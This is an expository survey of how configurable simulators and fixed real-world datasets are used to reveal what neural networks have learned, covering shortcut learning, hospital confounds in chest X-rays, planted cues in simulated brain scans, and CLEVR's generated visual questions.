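# Configurable simulators and fixed real-world datasets as tests of what a neural network has learned

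## Simulators, fixed datasets and what each can show

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the program's answers mostly match the labels, and nobody writes down the resulting rule. Researchers measure how well the network does by running it on examples kept out of training and counting the correct answers.

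The examples used to test a neural network usually come from a fixed dataset, a collection of real photographs, scans or human-written problems gathered once. A researcher can select among these examples but cannot set their properties. A configurable simulator is a program that produces images or texts, with their correct labels, from settings the experimenter chooses. Simulators include renderers that draw three-dimensional scenes, template systems that fill names and numbers into a problem, and generators of logic puzzles. Researchers use both fixed datasets and simulators to find out what a network has learned, which is harder than measuring how often it is right.

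### The score and the rule behind it

To find out what a network has learned, we need to know which features of the input would change its answer if they changed. A high test score can't establish this, because different rules can give the same answers on every test example. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with simple pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore classify them in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) or by location. A small network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when location no longer indicated the shape. It had been using location, which more test pictures with the original layout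 would not have revealed.

Models trained on real text can also score alike on an ordinary test but differ widely on a more targeted one. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences that break the crude rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps of this kind, the copies scored from 0% to 66%.

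In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They found underspecification in vision, medical imaging, language and health-record models. Biased data alone would not explain these differences, because networks trained identically would then have the same defects.

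### Cows and camels

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) reports that recognition software found cows in Alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled cows on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this observation into a thought experiment about cows on grass and camels on sand. The numbers that follow are invented.

A test set might contain 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 950 of them the animal stands on its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels, and in the other 50 the backgrounds are swapped. The training photographs have the same proportions. The species, the background, the light, and the animal's size and position are *factors*, properties that a simulator could set separately. The background is also a *confound*, a factor that varies with the correct answer, so a network can use it in place of the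 animal. A network that has learned "green means cow" has learned a *shortcut*, a rule that relies on the confound and fails once somebody removes or reverses the confound. A farm dog standing beside some of the animals is a *distractor*, something irrelevant that the network has to ignore to answer correctly.

Three quite different networks can earn the same mark on this test:

| What the network does | Right on the 950 usual photographs | Right on the 50 mismatched ones | Overall score |
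|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the background | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Reads a mixture of animal and background | 925 | 25 | 95% |
| Reads the animal, with one error in twenty | 902 | 48 | 95% |

Only the mismatched photographs separate them, and there are few of those. The standard error, or typical size of the chance error, for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 50% accuracy on 50 images, it is about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 36% to 64%. On 500 rendered images, it is about 2 points, and the range shrinks to 46% to 54%. If one photograph in twenty is mismatched, getting 500 mismatched photographs would require taking 10,000. Established benchmarks have the same problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates a standard error of 4 points for a model that solves half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

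Even the 7-point standard error may be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that conventional error bars are usually much too narrow on small test sets. For example, the conventional formula gives a standard error of exactly zero for the background-only network, which gets 0 out of 50 correct. Rendered images have a different problem, because many of them may show the same 3D model. Suppose the 500 pictures show only ten cow and camel models from many angles, and the network gets all pictures of a given model right or all of them wrong. Then there are only ten independent observations, and the standard error is 16 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for test items clustered in this way.

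A simulator also allows a more precise comparison than one between two averages. It can render the same cow in the same pose and light, once on grass and once on sand. The two images form a *counterfactual pair*, identical except for one factor. If the network's answer differs between them, the change in background caused the difference.

### What a setting looks like

The smallest simulator for the cow problem, described in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), generates lists of numbers instead of pictures. Part of each list stands for the animal and the rest for the background. One setting controls the share of cows, and another controls the probability that the background matches the animal. Setting them to 0.5 and 0.95 reproduces the proportions of the invented photographs, and lowering the second to 0.5 removes the link between animal and background. The background numbers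 are made a hundred times larger than the animal numbers so that a network is more likely to use them as a shortcut.

Synbols does draw pictures, small ones of letters and other written characters. Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), in *Synbols*, built it because a fixed dataset limits what one can study about learning when training and test data differ. A user changes the data by redefining a factor in a line of Python:

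```
sampler = attribute_sampler(scale=0.5, translation=lambda: np.random.uniform(-2, 2, 2))
```

This line sets every character to half size and draws its horizontal and vertical shifts from −2 to 2 instead of the default −1 to 1, so that some characters run off the edge. A second line requests 10,000 images. The program stores each image with its character, font, language, position, scale and rotation, and a mask of the character's pixels. It can also scatter other symbols over the image as distractors or to cover part of the character.

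Lacoste and colleagues used these settings to hold back part of a factor's range. They trained networks to recognise characters without the extreme rotations, then tested them on the top fifth of the rotation range. One small network's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 5.5%, and the best network's fell from 97.4% to 91.8%. Unfamiliar fonts lowered accuracy by only about a point for the same two networks, so novelty alone doesn't explain the drop. In a similar split by scale, the small network instead scored higher on the held-back sizes (71.8%) than on the ordinary test. The held-back characters were the largest ones, which are easier to read, so restricting one factor can also change how difficult the test is.

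Another experiment revealed a fault that had not shown up on a standard dataset. In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled images a person should label next. One common method requests the images on which the network's answer is least certain; another, BALD, aims to request only those whose labels would reduce the network's uncertainty. The two methods performed equally well on CIFAR-10, a fixed set of small photographs. Lacoste and colleagues then generated images of characters, with one in ten left blank. Blank images made up 68% of the first method's requests and 4% of BALD's, and the first method ended up performing worse than random selection. Because the generator records which images are blank, the researchers could count the wasted requests exactly.

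### What each kind of test gives up

The main advantage of a simulator is that researchers can change one factor while holding the others fixed. With a fixed dataset they can only sort existing images, and images sorted by background tend to differ in other ways too. CounterAnimals, a set of unedited animal photographs, has a "common" part with usual backgrounds and a "counter" part with unusual ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that every tested version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to captions, was more than 5 points less accurate on the counter part. In *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi examined which regions of each picture drove CLIP's answer and came to doubt that the backgrounds caused the drop. CLIP got 32.1% of the common part and 46.6% of the counter part wrong, but the share of error they traced to the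 background was nearly the same, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Most mistakes were confusions between similar species, such as taking a jaguar for a cheetah, and the two parts also differed in the animals' poses. The percentages traced to the background are uncertain because the method only estimates them, but the objection that sorting by background also sorts by other things does not depend on them.

Agarwal and colleagues then changed the backgrounds directly. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, hardly at all for some classes and by more than 50 points for others. That is far more than one would expect from the tracing. Part of the fall may come from flaws in the editing, and part from the settings, which include kitchens and living rooms for objects seldom photographed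 there. An intervention can change a factor well beyond its range in the original photographs, and the size of the effect then depends on how large a change the experimenter makes.

Exact labels are a more straightforward advantage of simulators. In the ordinary test that McCoy and colleagues used, all 100 copies of BERT got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong, and some of those examples are arguably mislabeled. A simulator computes each label from its settings, so the *ground truth* about the data is known, apart from bugs. Ground truth about the model, meaning what the network actually uses, is harder to establish. To get closer to it, researchers sometimes insert a *planted cue*, a confound put into the data on purpose, but they still have to check that the network uses it. A simulator can also generate unlimited new examples, so each test can use ones that the network cannot have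 seen in training.

A fixed dataset, however, has the real frequencies. The second network in the table, for example, is right on half of the mismatched animals. If one animal in twenty stands on the wrong background, those failures lower overall accuracy by 2.5 points. In a simulated world where half of the animals do, they lower it by 25 points. Only a dataset collected where the network will be used can show which figure matters there.

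Real-world datasets also contain factors that nobody thought to model. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such factors in the mistakes of GPT-4o, a model that answers questions about pictures. For example, an umbrella held in visible sunshine can lead a model to answer that it is raining. From 11,225 wrong answers on existing benchmarks, GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out 194 that a misleading cue seemed to explain. To test each suspected cue, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with it and ten without. They kept the 124 cases where at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower on the images with the cue.

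Ten images with the cue and ten without are a small sample. A model that was right half the time in both cases would show a gap of at least 30 points in the expected direction about 13% of the time by chance, so some of the 124 cues are probably false positives. OpenAI's o3 got 29% of the real questions right, below the 41% expected from guessing, compared with 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The low scores are partly a result of selection, since the questions came from another strong model's errors. Still, o3 had no part in choosing the cases, and it reached only 50% on the generated images with the cue. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) still starts from the concern that such models rely on backgrounds when the object itself is absent or contradicts them.

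### Training on simulated data and testing with it

Researchers use simulators in two ways. The first is to train a network from scratch on simulated data whose contents are fully known, to see what it learns with a given design or training method. Synbols is used this way, and so, mostly, is CLEVR, a collection of rendered shapes with generated questions. The second is to run an already trained network, usually one trained on real data, on simulated inputs to find out what it relies on.

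In *Investigating Neural Architectures by Synthetic Dataset Design*, Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) used a simulator that draws overlapping coloured rectangles, and the task is to say which lie on top. They set three conditions for such data: the labels must be unambiguous, each image must contain enough information for a perfect answer, and a network must be able to find that answer only if it has the ability under test. They argue that natural images cannot meet the last two. When they trained a U-Net, a common design for tasks that need an answer at every pixel, it had trouble linking clues from distant parts of the image. Adding layers that carry information across the whole image helped. Training and test images came from the same generator, so the difficulty cannot be due to unfamiliar material. It remains to be shown that the added layers also help on photographs, and Courtois and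 colleagues say that showing this was not their aim.

Courtois and colleagues also tested two leading depth-estimation networks, trained on natural images, on the rectangles without retraining them, and both did badly. Their output tended to be brighter towards the bottom of the picture, where the ground usually lies in a photograph, although nothing in the rectangles justified this. Courtois and colleagues interpret this as a habit learned from photographs, but add that poor results were to be expected on images so unlike the training data. That caveat limits what the test shows, because a network can behave strangely on a simulated input and sensibly on the real input it represents. This difference is called the *simulation-to-reality gap*, and measuring it requires real examples. Some scenes from 3DB, a simulator of rendered objects, were recreated in a physical room for this purpose.

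Yang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, on their generated misleading images and tested it on real questions with cues it had not seen. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, whereas training on the real questions alone raised it to 45.6%. There were only about 25 held-out questions, but a gain of 43 points is well beyond what chance would explain. Accuracy on ordinary questions dropped by 14%, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model had been using shortcuts to answer some of them.

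## A hospital cue in real X-rays and a planted cue in simulated brain scans

In medical images, the hospital that took a scan can be a confound, like the grass behind a cow. Hospitals use different machines and settings, which leave traces in the image, and they also treat different patients. If one hospital sees far more pneumonia than another, a network trained on X-rays from both can use these traces instead of the signs of disease in the lungs. Researchers have looked for such shortcuts in real chest X-rays and, with a planted cue, in simulated brain scans. The two main studies, from 2018 and 2024, used convolutional networks, which build their answers from local patterns in the image. Both networks were small by present standards, so their scores don't indicate how well the best current systems would do, but the same tests would work on newer networks.

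### Pneumonia detectors in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Labels taken from radiologists' reports marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and held out some patients for an internal test. They used the Indiana images only for an external test, on hospitals absent from the training data.

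They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
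| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. In many pairs from the pooled test, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from NIH. A network can rank these pairs correctly just by recognising the hospital. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs, ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and treats images from the same hospital as ties. If a share $a$ of the X-rays with pneumonia and a share $b$ of the others come from Mount Sinai, the rule's AUC is

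$$a(1-b)+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[ab+(1-a)(1-b)\right]=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{a-b}{2}.$$

The first term is the share of pairs that the rule ranks correctly, and the bracket is the share of tied pairs, which count half. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia X-rays in the two datasets and 20% of the others, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on the test images and got an AUC of 0.861, higher than the trained network's AUC within either hospital.

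The jointly trained network's score fell to 0.815 at Indiana, but the networks trained on a single hospital scored only 0.725 and 0.756 there. These differences are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. Pooling made the internal test greatly overstate how well the network would do elsewhere, but these scores don't suggest that it made the network itself worse.

Pooling has since become common for three-dimensional scans, on a much larger scale. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, examined 565,000 images from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs. They warn that pooled datasets can differ in how common a disease is, and that copies of one scan can end up in both training and test data. External tests like the one at Indiana would expose such problems, but they are becoming harder to arrange because the large collections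 already include most of the public datasets that could be used for them.

### Recognising the hospital and using it

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to name the hospital system from the X-ray alone. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One helpful feature was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But covering the token would not have hidden the hospital system, because when the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

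Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Another network correctly sorted all 6,254 test images, which were portable X-rays from Mount Sinai, by whether they came from the emergency department or the inpatient wards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could also use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers discovered only by looking through the images that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Nobody had planted this cue, and a simulator's designer would probably not have thought to include it.

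Newer datasets also contain cues that reveal their source. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a network could identify almost perfectly which of four public X-ray collections an image came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Such tests show that an image contains information about its source, but not that a pneumonia detector uses that information. *Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?* (2024) examined this difference in simulated brain scans with known cues. Information about a cue was present throughout the network, but a stronger trace did not necessarily mean the network used the cue to diagnose the disease.

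### Resampling the X-rays

To test whether a pneumonia detector uses which hospital an X-ray came from, Zech and colleagues selected patients to vary the strength of the link between hospital and disease. They assembled five groups, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and trained a network on each group. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals. The second column of the table shows how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia, calculated with the formula above.

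| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC on the two hospitals | Network's AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rises as the hospital becomes more informative, whichever hospital has more pneumonia. Pneumonia may be easier to recognise at Mount Sinai, where most X-rays came from patients too ill to go to the radiology department and the labels counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. These differences could explain a higher score when most cases come from Mount Sinai, but not a higher score when most come from NIH. The networks therefore most likely used the hospital as a shortcut.

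The decline at Indiana is less certain because the 95% ranges overlap. They are 0.645 to 0.819 for the network trained on the balanced group and 0.552 to 0.730 for the one in the top row. The evidence is stronger for the gap between internal and external scores, which was statistically significant for all four unbalanced groups and almost absent for the balanced one.

Resampling a fixed dataset lets an experimenter set how often recorded properties occur together, in this case hospital, pneumonia and sex. It cannot separate the hospital from properties that nobody recorded, and Zech and colleagues name the lack of detail about the patients as their main limitation. Resampling is also limited by how many examples of rare combinations the dataset contains. NIH had only 1,353 X-rays with pneumonia, so no selection of 10,000 NIH patients could have had a pneumonia rate above 14%.

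Most importantly, resampling doesn't change the images themselves, so an NIH X-ray keeps its token, contrast and other traces of NIH in every group. Nobody can check what a network would have predicted if Mount Sinai had X-rayed the same patient on the same day. The experiment supports a conclusion about the average behaviour of five networks, but it cannot identify the patients whose diagnosis depended on the hospital.

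Researchers can also resample only the test images. *Towards subject-level cerebral infarction classification of CT scans using convolutional networks* describes a test for a stroke detector in which each scanner model contributes equal numbers of scans with and without a stroke. In the formula, $a$ then equals $b$, and recognising the scanner doesn't help the detector. A second test set balances stroke and non-stroke cases within each decade of age. Balancing by scanner doesn't necessarily balance by age, so researchers need to address each suspected confound explicitly.

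### The same simulated brain with and without a cue

The simulator SimBA (Simulated Bias in Artificial Medical Images) can produce the missing comparison. Stanley, Wilms and Forkert introduced it in 2023. In *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024) used it to study a network that detects a simulated brain disease.

SimBA makes every scan by deforming a single template, a 3D image of an average brain with about 5.7 million voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels). To keep the deformations realistic, the researchers took 50 real brain scans and computed how the template must stretch and shrink to match each one. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to reduce the 50 deformations to the main ways the brains differ. SimBA can sample from these to generate new deformations within the normal range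 of human anatomy.

Each simulated scan combines up to three deformations. The first changes the shape of the whole brain to create a distinct subject. The second changes only the left insular cortex, a fold deep in the side of the brain, and determines whether the subject counts as diseased. The third, the planted cue, changes a different region and is present in only some scans. Stanley and colleagues matched the sizes of the subject and disease deformations across groups so that neither would become a second confound.

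The researchers generated 2,002 subjects, about half of them diseased, and gave the cue to 70% of the diseased subjects and 30% of the others, so a rule based only on the cue would be right 70% of the time. They made three versions of each subject: one without the cue, one with the cue next to the disease region, and one with the cue on the opposite side of the brain. Two versions of a subject form a counterfactual pair. They trained the same network on each version of the dataset, with the same starting weights and the same split into training and test scans, and repeated this with five sets of starting weights. Any systematic difference between the trained networks must therefore come from the cue.

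As with the X-rays, the shortcut improved the test score. Overall accuracy rose from 84.8% to 87.7% when the cue was near the disease region and to 86.8% when it was far away. But the errors became unequal between subjects with and without the cue. With the near cue, the network detected the disease in 94% of diseased subjects who had the cue and 74% of those who did not. It also raised a false alarm for 27% of healthy subjects with the cue, compared with 8% of those without. In the version with no cue, the same groups had differed by only about a point. Stanley and colleagues subtracted these initial differences and attributed a gap of 22 points in detection and 20 points in false alarms to the near cue. For the far cue, the gaps were 17 and 12 points.

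They suggested that networks use a cue more when it lies close to the disease, because the gaps were smaller for the far cue. The evidence for this is weak. The difference in detection is about eight of the roughly 175 diseased test scans with the cue, and the two brain regions differ in more than their distance from the insular cortex. The repeated runs changed only the starting weights, so they can't show whether a new set of simulated subjects would give the same result.

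### Trying to remove the cue's influence

Stanley and colleagues then tested three methods that are meant to make a network treat groups more equally. The simplest, reweighing, gives uncommon combinations more influence during training. In its standard form, each scan receives the weight

$$w=\frac{P(\text{cue status})\,P(\text{disease status})}{P(\text{cue status and disease status together})}.$$

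With these proportions, a diseased scan without the cue gets a weight of about 1.67 and a diseased scan with it gets 0.71. After weighting, the cue is no longer correlated with the disease in the training data. Zech and colleagues did something similar when they built their balanced group of patients, but reweighing doesn't discard any images. Reweighing reduced all the gaps to less than a point. Accuracy returned to 84–85%, its level without the cue, which suggests that the extra points had come from the shortcut.

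Unlearning is meant to erase the cue from the network's internal features. The researchers trained a second classifier to detect the cue from these features, then adjusted the features so that this classifier could only guess, while keeping the network able to recognise the disease. This worked on the second classifier, but a detection gap of 12 points remained for the near cue and about 5 points for the far one. The effects of the cue and the disease may be too similar for the method to separate fully. When the researchers applied unlearning to the scans without any cue, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 79.3%, so a hospital could make its classifier worse by trying to remove a suspected cue that isn't there.

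The remaining method trains separate models for scans with and without the cue. With the near cue, these models still differed by about 21 points in how often they detected the disease. The gap was 23 points in the version with no cue at all. One model's training group was 70% diseased and the other's was 30%, and this imbalance was enough to produce the gap. Stanley and colleagues could identify the cause only because they had the same subjects without the cue. On real scans, it would have been natural to attribute the gap to the cue.

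Results on real scans are more mixed. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a classifier trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. On X-rays from outside hospitals, it outperformed both an ordinary classifier and earlier methods for handling confounds. But MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that models adjusted to treat groups fairly at one hospital remained accurate on data from five others, though some again had large gaps between groups. SimBA's experiment shows that reweighing can work when there is a single, correctly labelled cue and the training and test scans come from the same generator. Hospitals seldom have those conditions.

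### How far planted cues resemble real ones

A simulator can only measure the effect of cues that its users think of. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, criticizes SimBA for using local deformations or changes in brightness as cues, when real scans contain many confounds that interact. In the follow-up study with simulated brains, *Where, why, and how is bias learned in medical image analysis models?*, changes in brightness influenced shortcut learning more than changes in shape when both were present. The reversed images at Mount Sinai were a brightness cue, so SimBA's results for shape cues may underestimate how readily a network would use such a cue. The 22-point gap was also measured with a 70/30 split, which a real hospital's data may not have.

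Finding unsuspected cues therefore still requires real data. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a tool that Johns Hopkins University developed with the US Food and Drug Administration to search medical datasets for hidden biases.

Once a cue is known, researchers can sometimes add it to real images or simulate a change in it. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* adds geometric shapes to photographs of dogs, with each shape matched to a breed during training. An ordinary classifier had an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) of 0.926 with the shapes and 0.419 without them. A network designed to ignore the background scored about 0.55 either way. *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery* simulates how real brain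 scans would look under different scanner settings. This comes close to the comparison that resampling cannot provide, as long as the simulation reproduces everything the scanner would have changed.

Another way to narrow the gap is to check whether simulated and real images lead to the same conclusions. *S-SYNTH*, which presents a simulator of skin images, reports similar trends by skin colour and lesion size in simulated and real images.

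Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) compared real cues with planted ones more directly in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. Boland and colleagues had previously trained networks on images with planted cues and attached small classifiers to successive layers. Noise spread over the whole image affected the early layers, while a red square in one place affected the later ones. Pedersen and colleagues applied the same technique to MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for chest X-rays, to see whether real cues follow this pattern. They expected a chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung, to behave like the red square, and scanner differences to behave like the noise.

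They conclude that the real cues behaved much like the planted ones, but their evidence is weak. Confidence in the diagnosis rose in the later layers for patients with a collapsed lung whether or not they had a drain, so the disease itself could have caused the increase. In the scanner comparison, one of the two brands had only four test images of a collapsed lung. The drain labels were also unreliable. Another network produced the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers inspected five images, they could see a drain in three that were labelled as having none.

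## CLEVR, rendered shapes with generated questions

Visual question answering means answering a question about a picture, such as "What color is the fire hydrant?" In the mid-2010s, one of the most widely used datasets was VQA, with about 204,000 photographs and 614,000 human-written questions about them. Many of these questions were easy to answer without seeing the photograph. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". For questions beginning "Do you see a", always answering "yes" scored 87%. One cause was that people saw the photograph while writing their questions, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one.

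CLEVR's rendered shapes and generated questions were meant to reduce this bias and make errors easier to explain. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *CLEVR* that a wrong answer about a photograph can come from failing to recognise an object, from poor reasoning or from missing common-sense knowledge, and the score doesn't show which. Simple shapes are easy to recognise, and common-sense knowledge doesn't help with them, so the remaining errors should mostly be errors of reasoning. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching him.

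### Balancing real photographs

Researchers train a model without images to measure how often it can guess the answer from the question alone. This baseline scored 48.2% on VQA. MCB, which won the 2016 VQA competition, scored 60.4% with images, only about 12 points more.

Goyal and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by pairing photographs. For each question, they showed workers 24 photographs similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, approximates counterfactual pairs, although the two photographs usually differ in more than the property the question is about. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, often because the object was too small to appear in the similar photographs or because the alternative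 was rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9% of the questions, the new answer was the same as the old one.

| Model | Trained and tested on VQA | Trained on VQA, tested on VQA v2 | Trained and tested on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

The blind model never sees an image, so harder images cannot explain why its score fell by 7 points on the balanced questions. The cause of MCB's 6-point drop is less clear. Goyal and colleagues attribute it to biases that MCB had learned from the questions, but they also note that the paired photographs look alike, which makes the visual task harder. MCB regained most of the lost points after training on VQA v2, partly because the new training set was about twice as large.

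A stricter way to score paired images is to count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for both images. A blind model gives both images the same answer, so it scores zero, as *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) points out for pairs of clip-art scenes. Another model that Goyal and colleagues tested, which did see the images, answered correctly for both in only 13.5% of pairs after training on VQA and 17.7% after training on balanced data.

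The blind model's 43% accuracy shows that VQA v2 still had a lot of bias. Johnson and colleagues argued that balancing complex questions requires an exact description of what each question means and what each image contains, both of which a simulator has.

### From a scene to a question

A program generates each CLEVR image from a random scene graph, which lists the objects, their properties and the spatial relations between them. Each scene has three to ten objects. An object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, in one of two sizes, two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and eight colours, which makes 96 kinds of object. The program prevents objects from intersecting, keeps each one at least partly visible, and leaves small gaps between them so that "left" and "behind" are less ambiguous. It then randomly shifts the camera and lights by a small amount and renders the image in Blender, a 3D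 graphics program.

Every question has a functional program, a series of simple operations that computes the answer from the scene graph. For example, "How many red things are there?" corresponds to:

```
count(filter_color(red, scene()))
```

The program for the question "How many red things are there?" takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones and counts them. Johnson and colleagues defined 90 question families, each with one template for the program and about four for the English wording. To produce a question, the simulator picks a family, fills in values such as "red" or "left", runs the program to get the answer and chooses a wording.

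Many combinations of values produce bad questions. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is ill-posed (it has no single answer) if several cubes are to the right of the sphere. It is degenerate if the scene has only one cube, because the reference to the sphere is then unnecessary. Trying every combination would take too long, so the simulator fills in one value at a time and discards a partial question as soon as the scene rules it out. If the scene has no sphere, for example, the simulator skips every question about what is next to one.

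This filtering matters more than it may seem. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) describes a newer set of 600 questions, generated from templates and CLEVR's scene graphs. An audit found faults in 138 of them. Questions about spatial relations were the worst, with 94 out of 150 either referring to more than one object or having more than one correct answer. A simulator has a complete record of the scene, but the accuracy of its labels also depends on the rules that turn scenes into questions.

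Finally, CLEVR uses rejection sampling, discarding some questions with common answers until the answers within each family are roughly equally frequent. The published dataset has 100,000 images and almost a million questions, and anyone can generate more with the code. But rendering is slow, and the makers of Elements, a simulator for testing explanations of a network's decisions, found CLEVR too slow for their purpose.

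### Long questions that are easy

The functional program shows how many operations a question seems to require, but a network may be able to skip some of them. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a scene that has a small brown cube at the front, a grey cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", and its program has seven operations:

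```
query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube,
  relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))
```

Read from the inside out, the program takes the whole scene, keeps the cylinders and checks that there is only one. It then finds the objects behind that cylinder, keeps the cubes, checks that there is only one and reports its colour.

To find out which operations matter, the researchers remove them, starting with the innermost, and run the shortened program on the whole scene. If it selects several objects, it returns all their colours.

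| What is left of the question | Objects selected | Colours returned |
|---|---|---|
| Cube behind the cylinder | Large cube | Brown |
| Cube behind any object | Large cube | Brown |
| Any cube | Both cubes | Brown |
| Any object | Both cubes and the cylinder | Brown and grey |

The *effective question* is the shortest version of a question that still gives the original answer. Here it is "What color is the cube?", which needs only four operations. The original question isn't degenerate, because the scene has two cubes and the reader needs the cylinder to know which cube the question is about. But both cubes are the same colour, so a network that ignores the cylinder can still answer correctly.

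When Johnson and colleagues plotted accuracy on questions about an object's properties against the length of the full program, longer questions seemed no harder. When they plotted it against the length of the effective question instead, every model made more errors as the length increased. The first plot didn't show the models' trouble with long chains of reasoning because many long questions didn't require one.

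The researchers used a similar method to find a shortcut in spatial questions. A network can often find "the purple cube in front of the metal sphere" by looking for a purple cube in the front half of the picture, without comparing its position with the sphere's. The researchers changed the programs so that "in front of" an object meant "in the front half of the picture", and likewise for the other directions. If the answer to a question stayed the same, position in the picture was enough to answer it, so they excluded that question. Without these questions, the best network did significantly worse on questions about properties. On counting questions, no network beat the blind model, and on questions about whether an object exists, none beat a program that always gives the most common answer.

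### What the 2016 networks had learned

Johnson and colleagues trained several kinds of network on CLEVR. The best one combined a convolutional network for the image, a recurrent network that reads the question word by word, and spatial attention, which gives more weight to some regions of the image. The convolutional network had been trained on photographs, and the researchers didn't adjust it for the rendered shapes.

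This network could often find an object and name its properties. But on questions about whether two objects had the same size, colour, material or shape, all the networks scored about 50%, no better than guessing "yes" or "no". Johnson and colleagues suggest that the networks could not keep one object's properties in memory while processing another.

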